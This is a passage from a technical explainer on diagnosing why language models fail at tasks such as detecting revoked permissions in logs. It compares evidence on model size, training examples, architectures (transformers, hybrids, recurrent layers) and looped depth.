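P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. By this formula, a topic with a tenth as many publications requires only about twice as many parameters. One likely reason for the difference is that S does not count repetitions of a fact, and further papers on a topic mostly add new things to remember. The formula explains only 60 percent of the variation, and Smith and colleagues warn that their study cannot show that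 frequency causes better recall, since they did not control the models' training data. The company would have to measure the trade-off for its own type of failure.

More examples can sometimes help more than making the model much larger. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite Wikipedia in many forms, such as paraphrases, questions and analogies, and continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rewritten text.

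| Model | Score on SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.3% |
| Llama 405B | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B with rewritten Wikipedia | 23.5% |

The third row shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can get better at remembering obscure facts with more suitable training text, so the first two rows alone don't establish that the task requires hundreds of billions of parameters. If the error rate falls with size, larger models are one remedy, but the company still has to test whether more examples would work at the current size.

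One way to tell is to train the 1-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter monitors with the usual number of revoked-permission logs and with ten times as many. If the extra logs fix both monitors, examples were the main shortage. If they fix only the larger one, the smaller one probably needs more parameters or an even larger share of examples. If neither improves, the test doesn't identify the cause, because both monitors could still be below a threshold.

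Training on the extra examples may take a lot of compute. Lin and colleagues trained their model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about as much compute as training a 64-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. The smaller model still takes much less compute to run, which matters for a monitor that has to read every log.

### Better examples and their limits

Repeating the same documents is much less effective than varying them. In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 7.4 percent to 15.9 percent with repetition, 25.7 percent with paraphrases and 66.3 percent with the more varied rewritten material.

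Researchers can also raise the frequency of each fact without adding text. Gu and colleagues discarded half of a set of 1.28 million biographies, so the remaining ones appeared twice as often. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to 37 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent of the biographies instead, accuracy was near zero. With Wikipedia biographies, they added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text fixed. When these entries amounted to 30 percent of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

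Adding ordinary text can dilute the examples or make them more useful. *Hubble* (2025) reports on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens with inserted passages. A password that appeared once was easier to memorise in the smaller training set, and models could forget passages that stopped appearing. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found the opposite for rare words. Models trained on 100 million words handled them better than models of the same size trained on 10 million, even when the rare words appeared equally often in both sets. Additional text can help a model learn a word because the word's meaning is connected to the rest of the language, unlike a password. Recognising a revoked permission probably also benefits from a general understanding of logs.

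According to *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025), models also retain less once the inserted facts become too frequent, although the threshold is higher for larger training sets.

Learning from extra examples also requires spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Including text that the model had generated itself nearly eliminated forgetting, except when the model was close to its capacity and could learn new information only by overwriting old information. If training on revoked permissions makes the company's monitor worse at detecting other errors even when self-generated text is included, that suggests the monitor needs more parameters.

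### Cases that are rare by nature

Violations that are rare in real logs can still be easy to produce artificially. The company knows what a revoked permission is, so it can generate thousands of logs in which someone uses one, along with matching logs in which the permission is still valid. It cannot do this for a form of misconduct that nobody has thought of, or for a fact recorded in only a few documents.

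Relying on size in such cases can require a much larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on references about climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would require about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

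For very rare facts, Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval: finding the relevant documents and placing them in the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the original 8-billion-parameter model answered 7.4 percent of the questions from memory and 65.9 percent when the prompt contained the right article. A monitor could similarly receive the company's current access rules with each log. But if the log already shows that someone revoked the permission, the monitor has the facts it needs and must be failing to use them, so more documents may not help.

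For unforeseen misconduct, the company can still train the monitor on a wide range of related violations and hope it learns a general rule. The OLMo models that learned the comparison task could apply the hidden order to pairs they had never seen, but they had seen many other pairs of the same tokens. New kinds of misconduct may have much less in common with the training examples. The company can estimate how well the monitor generalises by leaving whole categories of known violations out of training and testing it on them.

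## What do comparisons of architectures at equal compute show?

Changing a model's size or training examples leaves its architecture the same, so researchers test whether the architecture causes a failure by training two designs on the same text with the same compute budget. If a hybrid monitor then catches revoked permissions and a transformer with equal compute misses them, the difference probably comes from the design. How informative the comparison is depends on how the researchers define equal compute, and on whether they measured this failure or only an average over many tasks.

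### What can be matched

Researchers can try to match parameter count, training FLOPs, training tokens, the resources needed to run the finished model, and the effort spent tuning settings such as the learning rate. They usually cannot match all of these, because different layers do different amounts of arithmetic per parameter. When two such designs have the same number of parameters and training tokens, one uses more FLOPs, so matching their FLOPs requires making one smaller or training it on less text.

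*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does better or worse than a standard transformer depending on this choice. In a standard transformer, the internal state at each position has to both predict the next token and store information for later positions. The design inserts a blank token after every token of text, so that the original position mainly stores information and the blank one makes the prediction. Both positions use the same weights, so the design has as many parameters as a standard transformer, but it processes twice as many positions and uses up to 1.97 times the FLOPs for the same text.

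At equal parameters and equal data, the new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It also generated text almost as fast, because hardware can process the two positions together. At equal training FLOPs, the standard transformer could reach a lower loss at budgets below 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the new design could at larger budgets. That threshold is about enough compute to train a standard model with 1 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens. The largest of these equal-compute runs used only about twice the threshold, so the runs are weak evidence about models of commercial size.

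Much of the improvement occurred without separating the two jobs. A control model also received the blank tokens but used them for both prediction and storage. At the largest size, it achieved about 70 percent of the reduction in loss.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave the two jobs separate layers with their own weights. This design beat the standard transformer at all four sizes tested, with equal FLOPs and equal parameters. However, the parameter count left out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. In the comparison at 92 million parameters, including these tables brings the new design to 208 million and the transformer to 169 million. Kim also reports that the new design won when total parameters were equal.

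Tuning effort is easy to overlook, and it matters most for small models, which most architecture comparisons use. *Small-Scale Experiments* trained transformers with randomly chosen settings and found that 7.9 percent of runs at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have a 28 percent chance of including a run that close to the best loss for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. With 4 or 16 attempts per size, the scaling law either did not appear or was unreliable. It took 256 attempts to get an accurate one.

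A researcher who trains a transformer and another architecture with settings chosen for transformers gives the transformer an advantage. Giving each the same number of tuning attempts can also be unfair if one is harder to tune. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two kinds of transformer that differ in whether a rescaling step comes before each layer's main computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Post-norm was harder to tune, even though it got about four times as many attempts at the two smaller sizes. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. When the results were extrapolated to larger sizes, the winner depended on E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own E, but not if they shared one. Small models give a very poor estimate of E, so an extrapolated winner may reflect little more than noise in that estimate.

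### Programs with swaps and lookups

Merrill and colleagues compared transformers with hybrids on artificial tasks and as full language models. For the artificial tasks, they trained small models on short programs that encode the shell game with five variables, recalling one bit from a list, or state-based recall, which combines the two. Guessing scores 20 percent on the shell game and 50 percent on the other tasks.

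The results matched the theory. On state tracking, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. On recall, the transformer and the hybrid were nearly perfect, while the recurrent model scored 83 percent with 64 bits and 68 percent with 128. Only the hybrid could do the combined task at every length tested.

The recurrent model's trouble with recall is not the limit from the counting argument, since eight 16-bit numbers are enough to hold 128 bits.

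Merrill and colleagues then removed the extra factor that lets the recurrent layers swap stored values. This factor gives the memory update negative eigenvalues, which let it reverse the sign of part of the memory. Without it, accuracy on state tracking with 128 updates dropped to 22 percent for the recurrent model and 36 percent for the hybrid. The hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57 percent, close to guessing, but its recall did not change. This comparison is better evidence about the cause than the one with the transformer, because the two versions of each model differ only in this factor.

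The training conditions were favourable, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments. The programs for state tracking and for the combined task showed some intermediate values, which would seldom appear in the logs that a hybrid monitor learns from.

### The scaling ladder

Merrill and colleagues trained transformer, purely recurrent and hybrid language models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. In the hybrid, every fourth layer used attention. All three architectures had the same data and optimiser settings, and each run continued to 160 tokens per parameter. At 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, the researchers briefly lowered the learning rate to zero and recorded the loss.

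This gives 35 points per architecture, with enough variation in the ratio of tokens to parameters to separate the effects of size and data. But the points come from only seven runs, and the five points from each run share initial weights and data order, so they contain less information than 35 independent runs would.

When the researchers fitted all five constants of the loss law separately for each architecture, the uncertainties were too large to tell any of them apart. The parameter exponent was 0.252 for the transformer and 0.226 for the hybrid, and the data exponent was 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. The researchers then set both exponents to 0.22 for all architectures and fitted only E, A and B.

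| Constant | Transformer | Hybrid | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (parameters) | 71.8 | 70.1 | No |
| B (data) | 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0) | 83.7 (80.2 to 87.1) | Yes |

The estimates of E did not differ clearly either. With an exponent of 0.22, the difference in B means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce the data term to the same level.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the exponents are equal. When the exponents are fitted freely, the transformer benefits more from added parameters, and with very large amounts of data it needs fewer parameters than the hybrid to reach a given loss. At 10^22 FLOPs, this fit estimates the hybrid's loss to be 0.042 below the transformer's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 below to 0.06 above. The fitted laws predicted the losses of the 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 percent, so they describe each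 architecture well, but they are less reliable for the small difference between the two.

If only B differs, a transformer can reach any average loss that the hybrid reaches, given enough extra text. A lower E for the hybrid would be better evidence of an architectural limit in the transformer. But a blind spot could keep the transformer's loss above some minimum on a few tokens without visibly changing E. If the blind spot affects one token in 100,000, and the loss on those tokens can never fall below 3 nats, it adds at most 0.00003 nats to the average loss. That is over a thousand times less than the projected difference between the architectures.

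### The 7-billion-parameter models

Olmo Hybrid 7B has nearly the same recipe as the transformer Olmo 3 7B, but recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers. The replaced layers used sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens, so the baseline already lacked full attention in those layers. Recurrent layers have more parameters than attention layers of the same width, so the researchers reduced the number of heads (parallel units within a layer) from 32 to 30 and made some of them narrower. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the transformer has 6.8 billion, and they trained at about the same speed.

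The hybrid matched the transformer's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and matched its MMLU accuracy with 49 percent fewer. The table gives scores after pretraining (the main training, on about 6 trillion tokens) and after mid-training (further training on selected text). LBPP is a set of programming problems that the Olmo 3 developers did not use during development.

| Test | Transformer, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Transformer, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
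|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| LBPP | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

The hybrid was worse at code after pretraining, although in theory it should be better at tracking variables in programs. The code tests mostly involve writing working programs, so they may depend little on this skill. Mid-training, a relatively small amount of further training, closed the gap. A company that compared the models only after pretraining could have wrongly concluded that hybrids are bad at code.

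Mid-training was also less closely matched than pretraining. The hybrid used the data mixture of the larger Olmo 3 32B and twice the usual batch size, and the researchers merged the results of two separate runs, so the architecture may not explain all of the later improvement.

The comparison on long texts has a similar problem, because the two models used different methods to extend their context. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the transformer scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens and the released hybrid scored 85.0. With the transformer's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so more than half of its 14-point advantage came from the extension method. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

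Training the models as assistants changed the ranking again. After the last stage, which trained both on preferences between pairs of answers, the hybrid still led on MMLU (73.6 to 69.1) but trailed the transformer on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (10.1 to 23.5). Merrill and colleagues expect training data adapted to the hybrid to help, and they found its scores unusually sensitive to the software that runs the model.

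### Why expressivity might lower the average loss

Merrill and colleagues use a model of language modelling to explain why the ability to follow swaps should help a network answer general-knowledge questions. In this simplified model, text consists of many separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law. A network learns a task once it has seen enough examples, so it learns the common tasks first. The smooth decline in average loss is the sum of many such steps.

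They add a probability ε that the architecture cannot express a given task. The network can still approximate such a task, for example by memorising common cases, but this may take more parameters, more examples or both, and the result may be worse. Let T be the number of examples needed for an expressible task and T′ the number for an inexpressible one. Learning the task reduces the loss on its tokens by Δ or Δ′ respectively, starting from L₀. The average loss at unlimited scale and the data coefficient are then:

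E = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′

B = (1 − ε)ΔT^β + εΔ′T′^β

A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε. If approximations are worse than proper solutions (Δ′ < Δ), the smaller ε lowers E. If approximations are just as good but take more examples, it lowers B without changing E. The exponents stay the same because they depend only on how quickly task frequencies decline. The more expressive network can also learn ordinary tasks sooner, because it uses fewer parameters on approximations.

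Only B clearly differed, so the measurements best fit the explanation of equal quality, equal parameters and more examples. On this reading, the transformer has no architectural limit on the tasks that matter for average loss, because it approximates the tasks it cannot express, and its approximations are good enough on the cases that occur.

The size of the difference is harder to explain. If the hybrid can express every task, the ratio of the two coefficients implies that:

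ε × ((T′/T)^0.22 − 1) = 0.13

If a task that the transformer cannot express takes 10 times as many examples, about 20 percent of all tasks would have to be of this kind. If it takes 1,000 times as many, the share would still have to be about 4 percent. It seems unlikely that so much ordinary text depends on hard state tracking.

An ablation on the scaling ladder adds to the doubt. The table shows the average number of bits models needed to encode each byte of the correct answers to mathematics, code and general questions (lower is better).

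| Architecture | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Recurrent | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 layers | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The researchers matched the models by number of layers and width, not by parameter count, so the size labels are inexact. Hybrids in the 760-million column have more than 930 million parameters. But the versions with and without negative eigenvalues should be almost the same size, and their average scores are almost the same too, even though negative eigenvalues decided the state-tracking test. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may contradict their theory, although it is still unknown whether the version without negative eigenvalues can express some other problems that transformers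 cannot. More stable training could also explain part of the hybrid's advantage.

### Do models with the same loss have the same blind spots?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found much less influence of architecture. They recorded the losses of more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models from different points in training) on general text and on nine tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They then fitted curves that predict the loss on one data set from the loss on another:

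L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their lowest possible values for the training data used, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, but replacing a Llama transformer with the recurrent Mamba, or changing the model's size, hardly moved it.

The two papers' findings are compatible on averages. An architecture can determine how much training a model needs to reach a given overall loss, while the data determine how well a model with that loss does on each test. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes that its link between overall loss and task performance also holds across architectures. It recommends checking this each time, and in its comparison of pre-norm and post-norm, the link held on tests such as easy science questions.

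For revoked permissions, the assumption implies that a transformer and a hybrid with the same training data and overall loss would have about the same miss rate. Changing the architecture would then only make training cheaper, and the company would do better to improve its examples. If the logs require hard state tracking, the theory of Merrill and colleagues predicts instead that the transformer would miss more violations, because it would have matched the hybrid's overall loss by doing better elsewhere. If the logs require only a lookup of the latest entry, both views predict similar results.

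The company can test this by plotting each monitor's logit margin on revoked permissions against its overall loss, with one curve for each architecture. If the curves coincide, the architecture has little effect on the blind spot. If the hybrid's curve is clearly above the transformer's, the architecture probably matters.

The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues cannot replace such a plot, mainly because all nine of their tests consist of short questions, which need neither recall from a long text nor long chains of updates. The architectures could differ greatly on those skills without affecting any of the paper's curves. The main figures also average over the tests, though the paper gives individual curves too.

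Allen-Zhu gives an example of two opposite gaps that cancel out. In one task, 12-layer models had to follow four links through a shuffled list of 225. In another, they had to evaluate expressions with 16 operations.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following links | 93% | 43% |
| Arithmetic | 33% | 87% |
| Average | 63% | 65% |

A comparison based on the last row would conclude that the architectures are equivalent.

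An improvement in the average can also come from unexpected tokens. Kim designed the model with separate prediction layers after studying how transformers copy from earlier text, and compared it with a variant whose prediction layers read earlier storage layers. Tokens that a model could copy from an earlier passage made up 19.3 percent of the text but contributed only 8 to 14 percent of the improvement. The rest was spread over all kinds of tokens. A company whose monitor failed to copy information correctly would have gained less from the new design than the average suggests.

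### A retrieval test with thirty times the training

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) measured one skill in much more closely matched models. Each input is a series of 8 or 16 random vectors (lists of numbers) followed by a query, which is an imprecise copy of one of them. The model has to find that vector and report the one after it, transformed by a fixed rule. All the vectors are new in every example, so the model cannot succeed by memorising which vector follows which.

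Gonon and colleagues compared a transformer with four designs that do not use attention: GRU, S4, H3 and Hyena. All had 2.5 to 3 million parameters and needed about the same compute to train and run. The transformer reached the lowest loss possible given the noise in the answers, while the others levelled off at much higher losses. They still failed after 30 times as many training steps, and other combinations of depth and width did not help.

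This makes short training an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show what a larger model would do, because all the models were about the same size. Lack of memory is not the obvious cause either. Sixteen vectors with 32 numbers each come to 512 numbers, which a recurrent network with millions of parameters can probably hold. The network may not have learned to compare the query with what was in memory.

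The comparison also included only older recurrent designs, so it is evidence that attention helps with this kind of retrieval, but not that every recurrent layer is incapable of it. A transformer monitor has attention, so a lack of attention would not explain a failure to match a permission with its revocation in a short log.

### A whole architecture or one missing part?

Architectures differ in many details, and one small component can account for the whole gap between them. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for such components with a simpler recall task. The model reads 32 pairs, written in the form "A 2 C 3 F 9", and then must give the partner of one item. The table shows the average probability that models of different widths gave to the correct answer. Based and Mamba are recurrent designs that also contain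 a short convolution, which mixes each token's information with that of the few tokens before it.

| Architecture | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Based | 22% | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Mamba | 7% | 74% | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| Hyena | 0% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 30% |
| H3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The transformer has a clear parametric limit at width 16, because doubling the width removes the failure. Hyena improves with width and might eventually succeed. H3 does not improve, but four doublings of a small model's width are not enough to prove an architectural limit. A comparison at a single width would show only how the architectures rank, and at width 16 the transformer ranked below Mamba.

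Arora and colleagues then examined how the successful models found the answer. They changed the relevant key in the prompt (the "C" in the example), which made the model fail, and then restored the original internal state at one position at a time. If this recovered the right answer, the information had passed through that position. In the transformer and Based, this happened at the paired value ("3"). These models first linked each key to its value and later searched for the match. In Mamba, this link did not appear at the value, and the first layer sent the answer directly to the final query. Models with similar accuracy can therefore use different methods, which may fail under different conditions.

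Mamba learned the task when its convolution covered two tokens instead of the usual four, but failed when the convolution covered only the current token or was removed. Someone who had tested Mamba without the convolution would have blamed recurrence for the failure. Mamba did not need the convolution on a harder recall task in which keys and values can be far apart. There it learned a two-layer method like the transformer's.

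Allen-Zhu turned this component into a layer that can be added to any architecture, called a Canon layer. It adds to each token's representation a weighted sum of the representations of the current token and the three before it, with little overhead. With Canon layers, GLA, a weak form of linear attention, could follow four links in a chain instead of one, and became comparable to Mamba2. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba2's built-in convolution, its performance fell to the level of GLA without Canon layers. Much of Mamba2's apparent advantage over GLA therefore came from the convolution, a small component that GLA lacked.

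Canon layers also gave transformers two to four times the reasoning depth. With Canon layers in every architecture, transformers could still follow chains about twice as long as linear models could. Allen-Zhu attributes the remaining gap to errors that build up as linear models compress and retrieve information, not to a lack of memory. This gap is better evidence of a difference between the architectures than the original gap, because missing Canon layers no longer contribute to it.

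Every model in these experiments trained for a fixed number of steps, so Allen-Zhu interprets failures as slower learning, not as proof that an architecture can never do a task. Ordinary language-model training would not have revealed the differences between architectures reliably. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, benchmark scores varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between random seeds, but by only 1 or 2 points between architectures.

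A blind spot that Canon layers remove could still be a parametric limit, because a larger monitor might succeed without them. Adding the layers would then be a cheaper fix than adding parameters. Before paying for 256 billion parameters or replacing the architecture, the company could train its 1-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter monitors with and without the layers, using several seeds.

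## Can depth be varied while the parameter count stays fixed?

Larger models in a family usually have more layers as well as more parameters, so a scaling curve cannot separate their effects. If a larger monitor model catches revoked permissions that a smaller one misses, the extra parameters may have let it store more, or the extra layers may have let it carry out more steps in sequence.

One way to add layers without adding parameters is to make every layer narrower. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) did this with models of about 1.1 billion parameters. The loss was lowest, at 2.82, with 24 layers of width 1,792, and it was 2.98 with 80 layers of width 1,024. This design changes depth and width together, so the 80-layer network can take more steps but has less room at each position for intermediate results. Comparisons of shape can also depend on other design choices, such as how token positions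 are encoded. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), deep transformers beat wide ones on a planning puzzle by up to 11 percentage points with one encoding and by less than one point with another.

Looping changes a model's depth without changing its width. A model that runs the same four layers six times performs 24 layers of computation with the parameters of four.

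### Three models of the same width

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained three kinds of language model on 250 billion tokens of the same text:

- a plain model with 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters
- a plain model with only k layers, where k was 4, 6, 8 or 12
- the k-layer model looped 24/k times

The looped model has the same parameter count as the k-layer model and the same depth and FLOPs as the 24-layer model. If it beats the k-layer model, repetition helped. If it trails the 24-layer model, the reason is probably that it has fewer distinct parameters.

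The researchers tested four kinds of task: answering factual questions from memory, answering questions about a supplied passage, solving mathematical word problems, and "reasoning primitives". The primitives are simple made-up exercises, such as reading "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b" and giving the value of d. They measured how much of the distance between the two plain models looping covers:

gap closed = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

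With four layers, the shallow model scored 1.8 on questions answered from memory, the looped model 6.7 and the deep model 11.2. Looping therefore closed (6.7 − 1.8) / (11.2 − 1.8) = 52 percent of the gap between the shallow and deep models. On reasoning primitives, the scores were 19.4, 56.9 and 47.5, so the looped model outscored the deep one and closed 133 percent of the gap.

| Model | From memory | From a passage | Word problems | Primitives |
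|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| *Gap closed* | *52%* | *61%* | *77%* | *133%* |
| 12 layers | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| *Gap closed* | *37%* | *56%* | *282%* | *131%* |
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The raw scores show the split between tasks more directly. Three of the models in the table have a depth of 24, with 24, 12 or 4 distinct layers. As the number of distinct layers falls, the score on questions from memory drops from 11.2 to 9.3 to 6.7, while the score on primitives rises from 47.5 to 51.2 to 56.9. The memory score tracks the number of distinct parameters and the primitives score tracks depth, but the split is not absolute, since looping more than tripled the four-layer model's memory score.

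Looping also changed which errors remained at a given overall loss. Saunshi and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal loss and found that looped and plain models did about equally well on questions answered from memory, but looped models did better on questions about a passage and on word problems. Not every change of architecture has this effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Mamba and Llama models had almost the same loss-to-loss curves.

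### Where the split is less clear

The percentage is unreliable when the two plain models have similar scores. The 282 percent figure for word problems comes from dividing by a difference of only 2.6 points.

How much repetition helps on each kind of task also depends on which layers repeat. Saunshi and colleagues tried a version with 12 distinct layers that ran the middle four layers four times and the others once. It closed 94 percent of the gap on questions answered from memory but only 62 percent on word problems, whereas repetition usually closes more of the gap on word problems.

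In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Looping again helped on the primitives, but mostly not on the word problems. In three of the five comparisons in which the whole network looped, the looped model solved fewer word problems than the plain model with the same number of parameters. Nearly all these scores were below 6 percent, so the models may have been too weak for the test to show much.

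The percentage can become meaningless. On primitives, their 12-layer model scored 35.4, the same layers run twice scored 41.2, and the 24-layer model scored 34.6. The looped model scored highest, but the formula gives −725 percent because the 24-layer model scored slightly lower than the 12-layer one. Anyone who uses the measure on revoked permissions should first check that the deep model clearly beats the shallow one.

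In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with stronger models, all trained on the same 310 billion tokens. They compared a plain model with 1.4 billion parameters, a looped model of the same size and a plain 72-layer model with 3.9 billion parameters. The table shows the looped model after three passes through its 24 layers, which give it the same depth as the 72-layer model. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and DROP consists of questions about a passage.

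| Test | Plain 1.4B | Looped 1.4B | Plain 3.9B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 91% |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 81% |
| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 | 15% |

The DROP and GSM8K results fit the idea that these tasks mainly need depth. But looping also closed most of the gap on MMLU, even though MMLU tests knowledge. A benchmark's subject is therefore a poor guide to whether a model lacks depth or parameters, and the company would have to run the comparison on its own logs to find out.

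The shallow model needs its own training run. Stopping the looped model after one pass is not equivalent, because it was trained to make several passes. After one pass it scored 60.7 on GSM8K, while the plain model of the same size scored 69.1.

### Two bits per parameter

Questions answered from memory test both whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can retrieve it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, measured storage more directly. They generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, choosing universities, employers and other details at random, so the number of bits needed to record those details is known. They trained networks with 1 to 40 million parameters until each had seen every biography 1,000 times, then used the loss on the details to calculate how many bits the network had stored.

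The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold about 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. A date within a given century takes about 15 bits, so the model could store about 130 million dates if it stored nothing else. The figure depends on the method, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but this comparison relies only on the finding that looping made no difference.

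Looping did help when the networks had to use stored knowledge. In one task, they evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without generating intermediate steps. The table shows accuracy on expressions with 24 operations, the longest in the training data.

| Distinct layers | Run once | Looped to a depth of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
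| 12 | 34.8% | – |

Zhu and colleagues also trained networks on questions that combine three invented facts. Networks with more loops needed fewer distinct examples to learn the task. If looping removes a failure, more training examples might therefore also help.

If the monitor misses violations because it cannot store all of the company's access rules, looping should not increase the number it can store. If the log contains all the relevant facts, storage is less likely to be the problem and looping is more likely to help.

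### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated how many ordinary parameters a repetition can replace. All their models had an effective depth of 20 layers. Two layers at each end ran once, and the middle consisted of 16 layers run once, 8 run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. They trained 116 models on up to 2.15 × 10^19 FLOPs and replaced N in the loss law with an effective parameter count:

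N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec is the number in the repeated layers, and r is the number of repetitions. Repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one if φ were 1, and useless if φ were 0. The fitted value of φ was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

Four passes through the same layers are therefore equivalent to having 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times as many parameters in those layers, and eight passes to having about 2.6 times as many. In the paper's example, a 410-million-parameter model with four passes matches a plain model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. If the exponent held at much larger sizes, looping the company's whole 64-billion-parameter monitor four times would give it the average loss of a plain model with 121 billion parameters, but it would take as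 much compute to run as one with 256 billion.

The exponent depends on the loops' design and training. It fell to 0.38 when training computed gradients only for the later passes, and rose to 0.65 when the model had an extra channel to carry information between passes. Overall loss improved in both cases. If a looped monitor still misses the violations, the cause may be poorly trained loops.

The exponent φ also describes average loss, not a particular failure. Schwethelm and colleagues found higher exponents for factual knowledge and reading comprehension, though still below 1. On word problems and reasoning primitives, their models differed by no more than random variation, so the results don't establish how φ relates to reasoning.

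Looping at a fixed parameter count also uses more compute, which could by itself explain an improvement. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Parcae* by giving plain and looped models the same number of parameters and training FLOPs, so the plain models saw more text. With 140 million parameters and 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, the plain model scored higher on a collection of benchmarks, 10.5 to 9.0. With 6.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, the looped model scored higher, 16.2 to 15.0. Extra passes can thus be a better use of compute than extra text once a small model has seen a lot of text.

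Adding parameters often helps more than looping. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary looped models scaled worse than plain ones when FLOPs were equal and model size could vary. Looping is more useful to the company as a diagnostic experiment than as a replacement for a larger monitor.

### More loops at test time than in training

A looped language model can run any number of passes, but adding more after training rarely fixes a failure. Zhu and colleagues trained their models with up to four passes and tested them with up to eight. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 41.2 with one pass to 67.5 with four, then fell to 64.5 with eight. A 2.6-billion-parameter version trained to reason in writing fell from 76.4 to 39.3 on a test of olympiad problems. However, the models continued to give fewer harmful answers as the number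 of passes increased beyond four.

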